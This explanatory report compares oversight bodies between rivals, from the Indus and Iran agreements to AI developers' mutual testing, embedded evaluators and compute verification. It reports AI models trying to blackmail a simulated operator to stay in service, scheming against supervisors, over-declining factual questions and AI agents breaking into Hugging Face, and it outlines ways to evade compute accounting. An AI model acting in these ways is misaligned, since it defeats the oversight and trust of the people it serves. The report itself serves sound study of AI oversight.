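The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gives Pakistan most of the water from three western rivers that reach it through Indian-held territory. It lets India build hydroelectric plants on them but store only a little water. The Indus system supplies water to 80% of Pakistan's irrigated farming, according to Arab News' *Arbitration court says has jurisdiction in Pakistan's Indus waters case against India* (2025).

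The Permanent Indus Commission has one commissioner each from India and Pakistan. It exchanges river data, inspects works and is supposed to meet every year. Because any disagreement between two members is a deadlock, the Indus Waters Treaty sends technical questions they can't settle to a neutral expert, and legal disputes to a court of arbitration. The commission survived the wars of 1965 and 1971, but it has not held a regular meeting since May 2022. In January 2023 India formally asked to change the treaty.

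In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" (Asia News Network, *Pakistan hails Hague court's supplemental award in Indus Waters case*, 2025). The treaty has no withdrawal clause and ends only if both countries ratify another treaty to end it, but India stopped cooperating anyway, using a term the treaty doesn't contain.

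By then a court of arbitration was already hearing Pakistan's complaint about the design of India's plants. India had refused to take part from the start, but the treaty's rules allowed the court to proceed without it. A full court has seven members, two chosen by each country and three neutral umpires. If the countries can't agree on the umpires, outside office-holders such as the UN Secretary-General can select them. The court can work with the three umpires and any two other arbitrators, so it had a quorum with Pakistan's two even though India's seats were empty. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague supplied the secretariat.

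In May 2025 the court asked both countries whether recent events affected the case. Pakistan replied and India filed nothing, according to *Supplemental Award in Indus Waters Case* (2025) by IPRI, a Pakistani research institute. On 27 June the court ruled that it could still hear the case despite India's decision. The Express Tribune's *Pak IWT stance vindicated by arbitration court* (2025) reports that the court relied on the principle that one country can't end a properly started case by its own later acts. In August the court issued a further award interpreting the limits on how India may design its plants.

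India rejected both. Its foreign ministry called the court's creation a serious breach of the treaty and its awards void, according to Scroll.in's *India rejects arbitration court's ‘ruling' on Kishanganga, Ratle power projects*. India had long argued that only a neutral expert should handle the technical dispute, and that parallel proceedings before a court broke the sequence set out in the treaty. A country that objects to a procedure is unlikely to treat its result as a reason to return.

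The rulings had little visible effect on India's behaviour in 2025. India did not return to the commission. In early May, before the first ruling, it had flushed silt from two reservoirs on the Chenab river, although the treaty allows flushing only during the monsoon season. In August, it warned Pakistan of floods, but through its diplomats and on humanitarian grounds, so the warning did not count as cooperation under the treaty.

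Most of the water kept flowing because India's existing plants can't hold much of it back. Pakistan can measure the flow once the rivers cross the border, but it can't tell from a gauge whether a sudden drop came from the weather or from a closed gate. India will be able to hold back more water as it builds more storage. The arbitral awards may matter more then, because they define what Pakistan can claim if the two countries resume the treaty or negotiate a new one.

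### Iran and the sanctions that returned without a decision

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did not give the rival sides equal seats on its Joint Commission. Iran held one of the eight seats, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union held the others. Under the agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and wide access for inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for relief from sanctions. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a dispute over access to a site, five votes were enough for the commission to advise on a solution, so Iran, Russia and China together could not block this advice.

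The agreement also had an unusual default, known as "snapback". Any participant could notify the UN Security Council of what it believed was a serious failure to keep the agreement. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep the relief in place. Such a resolution needed nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. Britain or France could therefore make the sanctions return by vetoing it, even if the other fourteen members supported it. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, as they could have against an ordinary proposal to impose sanctions.

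Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the 19 September vote on continuing the relief as four in favour, nine against and two abstaining. Russia and China tried to gain another six months a week later but failed, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. The Council had not found that Iran broke the agreement, and the British representative told members that the rule required only a notification.

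Snapback avoids deadlock but leads to disputes over who may trigger it. Russia objected that the three European countries had broken the agreement themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. China blamed the United States, which had left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions before Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. The United States had also tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant because it had left the agreement.

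A default can restore a rule without making everyone obey it. The National's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025) reported a warning that some countries might enforce the sanctions while others rejected them. It also reported that Iran might stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Iran and its partners could claim that nothing had changed.

Snapback did not restore inspections. Iran had been cutting back access since 2021, and it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void after the sanctions returned. By late November, inspectors had made about a dozen visits to undamaged sites. They had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants and could not account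 for roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The bombing and the law already explained most of the lost access, so snapback was at most a further cause.

The penalty had also lost most of its use as a threat. While the sanctions were suspended, the European countries could and did offer to extend the relief if Iran let inspectors back in. Once the sanctions returned, they could only offer to negotiate them away again, which needs a new decision that any permanent member of the Security Council can veto. In November 2026, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) still listed a war in Iran among the subjects of the Shenzhen talks.

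| Case | The body | The information | The restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, from February 2023 to its expiry | The commission did not meet | Satellites could detect a large build-up but could not count warheads | Russia stayed roughly within the limits |
| Indus Waters Treaty, in 2025 | The commission did not meet, but the arbitrators continued | River gauges, satellite pictures and some flood warnings | Mostly held, largely because India had little storage |
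| Iran agreement, in late 2025 | The Joint Commission had lost its role, but the IAEA continued | Some inspections, none at the bombed enrichment plants | Nobody outside Iran could confirm it |

### Would rivals join a body that is costly to leave?

A government that may need to leave an agreement will hesitate to sign one with a heavy penalty for leaving. If negotiators insist on the penalty, they may lose the agreement, or get one with obligations so weak that no party would want to leave. New START's easy withdrawal terms may have helped it win approval in the US Senate, where treaties need two thirds of the votes.

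However, a party also benefits when its rival faces a penalty for leaving. In the earlier ceasefire calculation, a 20% monthly chance that the rival would walk out cut the value of the ceasefire from 10 points to 3.6. If a penalty lowered that chance to 5%, the value would rise to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 6.9 points. Each side would therefore gain 3.3 points from the other's penalty. A side that saw a one in four chance of ever incurring the penalty itself should accept a penalty of up to about 13 points. A side that already planned to leave would refuse, which would give its rival useful information before signing.

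A penalty for withdrawal can protect a monitoring body only if it applies to both sides. The snapback of UN sanctions could punish Iran, but the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 without facing anything similar. Iran's next negotiators have good reason to ask for a penalty that applies to both sides or for no penalty. On the Indus, India is upstream and can hurt Pakistan by leaving the treaty, while Pakistan has little to withhold in return.

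An expiry date can make a harsh rule easier to accept, but it also creates a deadline for using the rule. Snapback was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect, so Iran had accepted the risk for a fixed period. The European countries triggered it about seven weeks before they would have lost the power for good, although waiting might have given the new talks with the inspectors more time.

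Several of the other devices reduce what the remaining side loses when its rival walks out, without punishing the rival for leaving. Examples are a satellite, a secretariat funded in advance, and a law requiring a government to report to its own legislature. Rivals should find these easier to accept than sanctions, though a party that joined mainly for its veto may still object because they make its absence matter less.

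## What joint oversight have rival AI developers proposed?

A ceasefire body checks promises that both armies have signed, but rival AI developers have mostly made their safety promises separately, so they have to agree on what to monitor before they can monitor each other. By early December 2026, they had tested each other's models once, discussed a contract for doing it again, let outside inspectors into their own offices and begun planning a shared standards body. None of the arrangements then in operation gave rivals equal seats.

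The rivals here are frontier AI developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The main ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They switched off some safeguards outside the models, such as filters on dangerous requests, because these would have hidden how the models themselves behaved. Both published their results on 27 August.

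*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's team tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations that gave them a chance to misbehave. The team checked whether the models flattered users, reported wrongdoing to outsiders, tried to avoid being shut down or helped people do harm, and whether they could undermine their own testing and supervision. It judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, to be about as well behaved as Anthropic's own models or better. The general chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely to help with misuse. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o4-mini also resisted misuse less well than o3, and the models' help included detailed instructions for making drugs. Models from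 both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to stay in service.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether users could talk Claude out of its safety rules, whether it followed the right instructions when two sets conflicted, how often it invented facts, and whether it schemed against its supervisors. Claude did well on conflicting instructions. In some tests of factual accuracy, it declined to answer up to 70% of questions, which avoided errors but made it less useful. Scheming rates averaged below 25% across all models, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, and reasoning models had both the highest and lowest rates.

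Each company had a commercial reason to find faults in the other's product, like the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. The most persuasive results are therefore those that went against the tester's interest, such as Anthropic rating a competitor's models as highly as its own. But the two companies also shared an interest in not alarming customers and regulators, and each chose which tests to run. They issued separate reports and had no procedure for settling disagreements about the results.

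The reports were also out of date almost at once. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-5, before publishing its report, so customers were already moving away from the models tested.

Access also depended on goodwill. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI's engineers of breaching Anthropic's terms of service. Anthropic promised to keep access open for safety tests but had no obligation to do so.

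### A contract with an unknown outcome

Early in 2026 the two companies and their lawyers discussed a binding contract that would have fixed that, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Each company would have searched the other's models for weaknesses and dangers, using the same software connection that paying customers use. The contract would have covered only commercial models, not unreleased ones, and each side would have promised not to keep the other's data.

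The promise about data addresses a real commercial danger, because a developer can train its own model on the answers of a rival's model and cheaply copy some of the rival's abilities. But an inspector who keeps no records will struggle to defend a finding that the other side disputes. The companies could solve this by leaving a sealed copy of each test with an outsider.

A bigger weakness of the draft contract is that it excludes unreleased models. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* points out that agents attacked real companies during pre-release testing. Tests under the contract would have begun only after that stage.

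It is not clear whether the companies ever signed a deal. The Information's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*, says only that they came close. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for an investment site, says the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage. That may be right, but confirming it would require a statement from one of the companies.

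Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the Grok models, has called for rivals to review each other's models before release. This would cover the period that the draft contract left out, but it would also show competitors an unfinished product. Someone would have to decide whether a reviewer's objection blocks the release, which would let every company hold up its rivals' products, or is only a complaint.

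### Outside inspectors with employee-like access

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have. These "embedded evaluators" would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

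Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said within days that OpenAI would do the same. Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan and that Musk had not outlined any policy.

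Both companies have since given outside evaluators access. Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and agreed to give six METR staff access similar to its own risk team's. Punto Informatico reports that the evaluators may not hold shares in Anthropic or take its money. They can see almost everything except users' data, legal material and the design of the models. METR will publish its own analysis. Anthropic cannot stop publication, but it can require METR to black out information in categories agreed beforehand.

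Anthropic also contacted other evaluators, including the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It will sort them into three tiers that differ in how much an evaluator may see and whether it needs permission to publish. An evaluator that needs permission is more like a consultant than an inspector, since the company can stop it from publishing unwelcome results.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.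 Evaluators can see source code, training data and unfinished models when their work requires it.

METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and can hold them to similar standards without either company seeing the other's secrets. But neither company gets to inspect the other directly. A rival's engineer would have a strong motive to find a violation, as Argentine inspectors do in Brazil's nuclear plants. METR has a weaker motive, and it depends on the companies to let it back in next year. One remedy would be to let each company send METR questions to investigate inside the other, while learning only what METR publishes.

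The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the access is as full as Amodei promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he praised the commitment but argued that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because companies have intellectual property to protect and find the arrangement expensive. Anthropic's exclusions partly support his doubt. But an evaluator can check whether the company investigated an incident without knowing the model's design, and six people with access to staff conversations can learn things that no test through a customer account would reveal.

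### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then running Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI similar to the regulator of American stockbrokers, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei published his essay. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the companies had been cooperating for several weeks (Kitson's *OpenAI, Google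 and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026)).

OpenAI said only that the companies were working on the authority, though some websites described it as already launched. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gave the end of 2026 or early 2027 as the hoped-for launch date, citing people familiar with the plan. Stan (2026) also called it a plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

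The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also decide who is qualified to audit a developer and turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices. The last task matters most for monitoring, because an inspector can check a rule such as "report a break-in within three days" much more easily than a promise to develop AI responsibly. The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. A US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already does some testing, but some planners think it has too few resources.

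Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an order to create a public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

The planners also discussed possible leaders for the authority, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who heads METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of these people had not been approached. Appointing Barnes or Christiano would raise a question of independence, because the authority is supposed to certify auditors such as METR and set rules for developers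 such as OpenAI.

### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

The brokers' regulator is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine them or ban people from the industry. The law gives FINRA most of its power, even though its funding and duties make it look like an industry policing itself.

Almost every American firm that sells shares to the public must belong to FINRA, so a firm that leaves has to close most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA's board must have more members from outside the industry than from within it, and small firms elect some of the industry members.

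The Standards Authority would begin without government oversight, and no law would require developers to join. Stan notes that its enforcement powers have not been set out. The Authority could still withhold a certificate, which would hurt a developer if large customers or insurers asked for one. But a company that expected to be refused one could leave and say it disagreed with the standards. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July, argued that design choices would decide whether a regulator modeled on FINRA worked. The two choices that matter most for keeping members from leaving are compulsory membership and a public agency above the regulator, and both need a government.

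### The White House accord and later pledges

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and relies on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company.

On 3 December US officials met the signatories of the AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and each will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

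The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed a new regulator. They may have found the accord easier to accept because each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. Directors have a duty to shareholders, which gives them some reason to worry about a costly accident, but also about falling behind. The accord gives signatories no right to see each other's reports.

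In November ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. Google and Meta did not sign. It is unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. On 4 December several of the large developers attended the launch of principles at Buckingham Palace. The principles would make developers share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but their backers do not intend them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

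### Does any of this amount to equal seats?

| Proposal | Who sits | What they may see | Who decides | What a breach costs | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests, 2025 | No joint body; each tested the other | Public models, with some safeguards off | Each published its own results | Nothing beyond bad publicity | Nothing to leave, as the tests ran once |
| OpenAI–Anthropic contract, discussed in 2026 | The same two companies | Commercial models; no data kept | Unspecified | Legally binding, but remedy unspecified | Unspecified |
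| Musk's call for review by rivals | Rival developers | Models before release | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders, including METR at both companies | Much of what staff see, with exclusions | Evaluators write findings; the company decides what to change | Bad publicity | The company ends a voluntary commitment |
| Standards Authority, planned | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |
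| White House accord | Each company's own board committee and auditor | The company's own safety controls | Each company's committee reviews compliance | No legal penalty | The company stops complying, as the accord is voluntary |

*"Unspecified" means that the companies' statements and press accounts have not settled the point.*

Only the mutual tests, the draft contract and Musk's idea are reciprocal. The first two gave both companies the same rights, but there is no committee on which both hold seats and could make a joint finding. With the evaluators and the accord, each company invites outsiders separately. Anthropic has no vote or inspection right to lose if OpenAI stopped complying.

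The Standards Authority is the only plan that could become a body with equal seats. Equal seats keep either side from outvoting the other when there are two members, but not when there are three. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had one seat each and decided by majority vote, any two could find against the third. Requiring unanimity would restore each company's veto, but it would also bring back the deadlocks. Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so OpenAI might not regard the other two as independent judges.

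The Bangladesh Accord, with its independent inspector and binding arbitration, may be a better model for the companies. Embedded evaluators could inspect, and a contract like the one OpenAI and Anthropic discussed could provide for arbitration. AI companies, like the clothing brands in the Accord, have assets that a court could seize to enforce a ruling.

### Is a standards body a cartel?

The Straits Times reported that the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller developer, used the word "cartel" about the plan. His complaint raises the risk that a club of leading companies could limit competition among its members or keep others out.

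Rules that are the same for everyone can still keep others out. If certifying a model cost $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.025% of its revenue, while one with $100 million would pay 5%. Standards can also favour the methods the large companies already use. Developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, would struggle to meet a rule that relied on the developer being able to switch a model off.

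According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be evaluated in the first round, and the authority's standards would apply only to models above a certain level of capability. That would spare small companies the burden for now. But the authority would set that level itself, so its member companies could decide when a growing competitor had to follow their rules.

Even if Google and OpenAI watched each other closely, they could still agree on a standard that benefits them both at the expense of companies with no seat. Paraguay's two largest parties reportedly made a similar deal over other parties' votes. FINRA reserves board seats for small firms and gives the majority to people from outside the industry. These are reasonable protections, and the authority could copy them without a new law.

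Cohere signed the Paris call, which also asks developers to accept independent testing and common technical standards. This suggests that its objection is to who writes the rules.

### Would antitrust law allow it?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The companies have worried for years that it could limit their cooperation on safety. Anthropic (2023) asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits, and Amodei conceded in his September essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent even a coordinated pause with verification.

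The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. An agreement to release fewer or weaker models looks like an agreement to cut output, which courts usually condemn without asking whether it did any good. A safety motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on its members competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering was dangerous, but the Court refused to treat competition itself as a danger.

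Common testing standards are legally safer, because courts weigh their benefits against their harm to competition. They can still create liability if competitors rig them. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who defeated a proposal to approve plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies could be liable to a plastic manufacturer.

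Government supervision reduces the risk of a lawsuit, which is another difference between FINRA and the authority. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas dealer without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed him to sue, partly because no public agency could review the exchange's order. A Standards Authority without government oversight would be in a similar position if it harmed a developer by refusing a certificate.

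Private parties can also sue and recover three times their losses. A class action in September 2026 made that risk more real for the AI companies, though the allegations in a complaint are unproven until a court rules on them.

Embedded evaluators largely avoid the legal problem because no rival learns another's plans and each company decides separately how to respond to a finding. Mutual tests carry slightly more risk, but limiting them to commercial models reduces it, because any customer can already use those models. The companies therefore have legal as well as commercial reasons to prefer the weaker forms of oversight. An agreed slowdown has the greatest need for both monitoring and government permission.

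### What happens to a company that breaks its word?

Embedded evaluators may detect most violations, but detection deters only if the violator loses more by being caught than it gains by cheating. In the earlier ceasefire example, an army stood to lose far more than it gained. But if a company gains 2 points by releasing a model early and loses 1 from a bad report, it will release the model early even if it is certain to be caught.

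Amodei replies that damage to its reputation hurts a company more than people think. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became more interested in that practice. This account comes from one interested party, and Mowshowitz points out that applicants may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Reputational pressure also works better in hiring and sales than in a decision that determines who leads the market.

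Developers face some legal pressure outside these schemes. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. American regulators can also treat breaking a public promise as deceiving consumers. This helps enforcement, but it gives companies a reason to keep their pledges vague, because a specific pledge may expose them to more risk.

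Amodei accepts that voluntary action is not enough. His November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems may improve themselves, and govern the pace of progress. Such a law would prevent a company from ending its inspections by withdrawing a voluntary commitment.

### Who is missing from the table?

Even a fair agreement among the developers would leave out most of the people it affects. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should police itself at all. He points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A general slowdown would tend to preserve the leading company's position, whatever the company's motives.

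In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei answers that companies should set standards while legislators work, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. That is a fair argument for starting without a law, but it doesn't explain why the public should have no seats in the meantime. The companies could give outsiders a majority of the seats, as FINRA does.

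Outside members would help with the monitoring as well as with fairness. Two developers could keep quiet about each other's incidents, as the armies did about their guns and mines, because a scandal at one could bring regulation on both. A member who represents customers, or the companies that the agents attacked, would have no reason to keep quiet.

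## Could rival AI developers verify each other's restraint?

AI companies' safety promises so far mostly concern how they test and supervise their models. A promise to slow down would need a different kind of inspection, because a company could break it inside a data centre without releasing anything. The easiest promise of this kind to check is probably a temporary limit on the size of training runs, the long computations that produce models. Specialists measure that size in arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

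### What would count as a violation?

Suppose developers A and B each promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in the next twelve months. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the limit would allow a run five times as large.

If one AI chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, it completes about 10²¹ in a month. Breaking the limit therefore takes about 100,000 chip-months, meaning 100,000 chips for one month or 10,000 chips for ten. (Newer chips are faster, so a violator would need fewer of them.)

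With their cooling, 100,000 such chips draw roughly 150 megawatts, which is hard to hide from satellites or a power company. The slower run draws about 15 megawatts, no more than some factories, but inspectors have ten months to find it. If they have a 22% chance of finding it each month, it would go undetected for all ten months only about 8% of the time. At the same monthly chance, a one-month run would go undetected 78% of the time, though its size should make it easier to spot.

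Researchers disagree about where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set size, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 10²⁴, a developer could break the limit in a month with a thousand chips, so inspectors would have to watch small sites as well. The proposal with that limit would start licensing or monitoring at the equivalent of 16 H100s. At 10²⁷, breaking the limit takes a million chip-months, which is much easier to detect, but the limit restrains fewer developers.

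### Accounting for the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. Each developer would declare how many AI chips it has, where they are and what they have been used for. Inspectors would check those declarations and calculate whether the unexplained chip time is enough for a violation, much as Argentine and Brazilian inspectors balance their uranium accounts. When they wrote the report, Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI, though the report gives only their own views.

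Say A declares 50,000 chips. Each month it uses 35,000 of them to answer customers' questions and 12,000 for permitted training, while 3,000 sit idle or under repair. Inspectors can confirm all of this except 30% of the customer work, which leaves 10,500 chip-months unexplained each month. After three months the total is 31,500, far too little for a forbidden run, but after ten months it is 105,000, which is enough. Because these gaps add up, a longer agreement needs more accurate accounts. To rule out a violation over a whole year, inspectors would have to confirm a little over three quarters of the customer work.

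Accounting also fails if A has undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could together finish the forbidden run in a month, and none would stand out. Chips are easier to track because few companies make them. Belfield reports that many steps in their production have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while the nuclear goods that governments control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

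Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure no one removes any. A chip could also prove its location remotely by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply shows that the chip is near the server. But each chip signs its replies with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the location. Both methods need a reliable starting count, which is hard to get when companies have been buying chips for years and smugglers have been selling them.

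### Inspecting without learning trade secrets

Counting a developer's chips reveals how much computing power it has, which its rivals would like to know, but not how its models work. Checking what the chips are doing is more sensitive.

Inspectors could limit the connections between chips instead of examining the work the chips do. Training spreads a model over many chips that constantly exchange large updates, whereas answering a customer sends out only a little text. If each group of, for example, 128 chips had fast connections within the group and very slow connections to everything else, it could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access and monitoring, but no access to code. Applied to the 35,000 chips that serve A's customers, it would cover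 the part of the account that inspectors found hardest to confirm. It would become less reliable if developers learned to train with much smaller updates.

The chips doing permitted training need their fast connections, so inspectors would have to check A's log of that work. They could pick entries at random and repeat the computation. If a tenth of the entries were false, the chance of finding at least one by repeating 20 of them would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But the repeated work includes A's code and data, so it would have to run in a data centre that both companies trust not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

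A device attached to each chip could do the comparison instead. It would save snapshots of the chip's memory, check them against the declared work and report only whether they match. Some designs would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with the device. Engineers from both companies would have to examine the design and the finished hardware, because A would suspect that any device B had built was being used to spy, and B would doubt the reports from any device A had built.

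If rival developers don't trust each other's staff, a neutral inspector could collect the readings and give the joint body only the result. Both developers would still need to see enough of the method to believe the result. Brazil reached a similar compromise when it covered its centrifuges but let inspectors measure the uranium going in and out.

### Which methods are ready?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sorts the options into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance alone. The working paper, which had not been formally peer reviewed, covers activities that use thousands of chips for several months. It would therefore only partly cover a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which a thousand chips could break in one month.

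| Layer | What it could show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has been doing | Some features are common, but using them for verification raises unsolved problems | Insecure chips may need replacing |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs development, though some versions could fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
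| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work adds up to the total | Needs development and trusted computers for the analysis | A developer may design false work to match the readings |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whether staff know of a violation | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Whether their accounts agree | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
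| National intelligence | Hidden sites, chips or plans | A state can act alone | Other parties cannot easily check the evidence |

*The table condenses the assessment by Baker and colleagues.*

The technical layers could provide the most precise evidence but are the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version of the attached device in less than two years, but that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. An agreement signed in December 2026 would have to rely mainly on visits, cameras, interviews and informants.

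Informants may be useful even if each one is unlikely to report. If 25 people know about a secret run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%. With 110 people it is about 67%. These figures are illustrative and assume that each person decides independently, but people who work closely together may all stay silent for the same reason. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, a secret run will also need fewer people, so informants, the easiest method to start with, will become less effective.

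Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The default outcome then favours inspection, because a party gains nothing by keeping inspectors out and arguing about procedure.

### Commitments that leave less to measure

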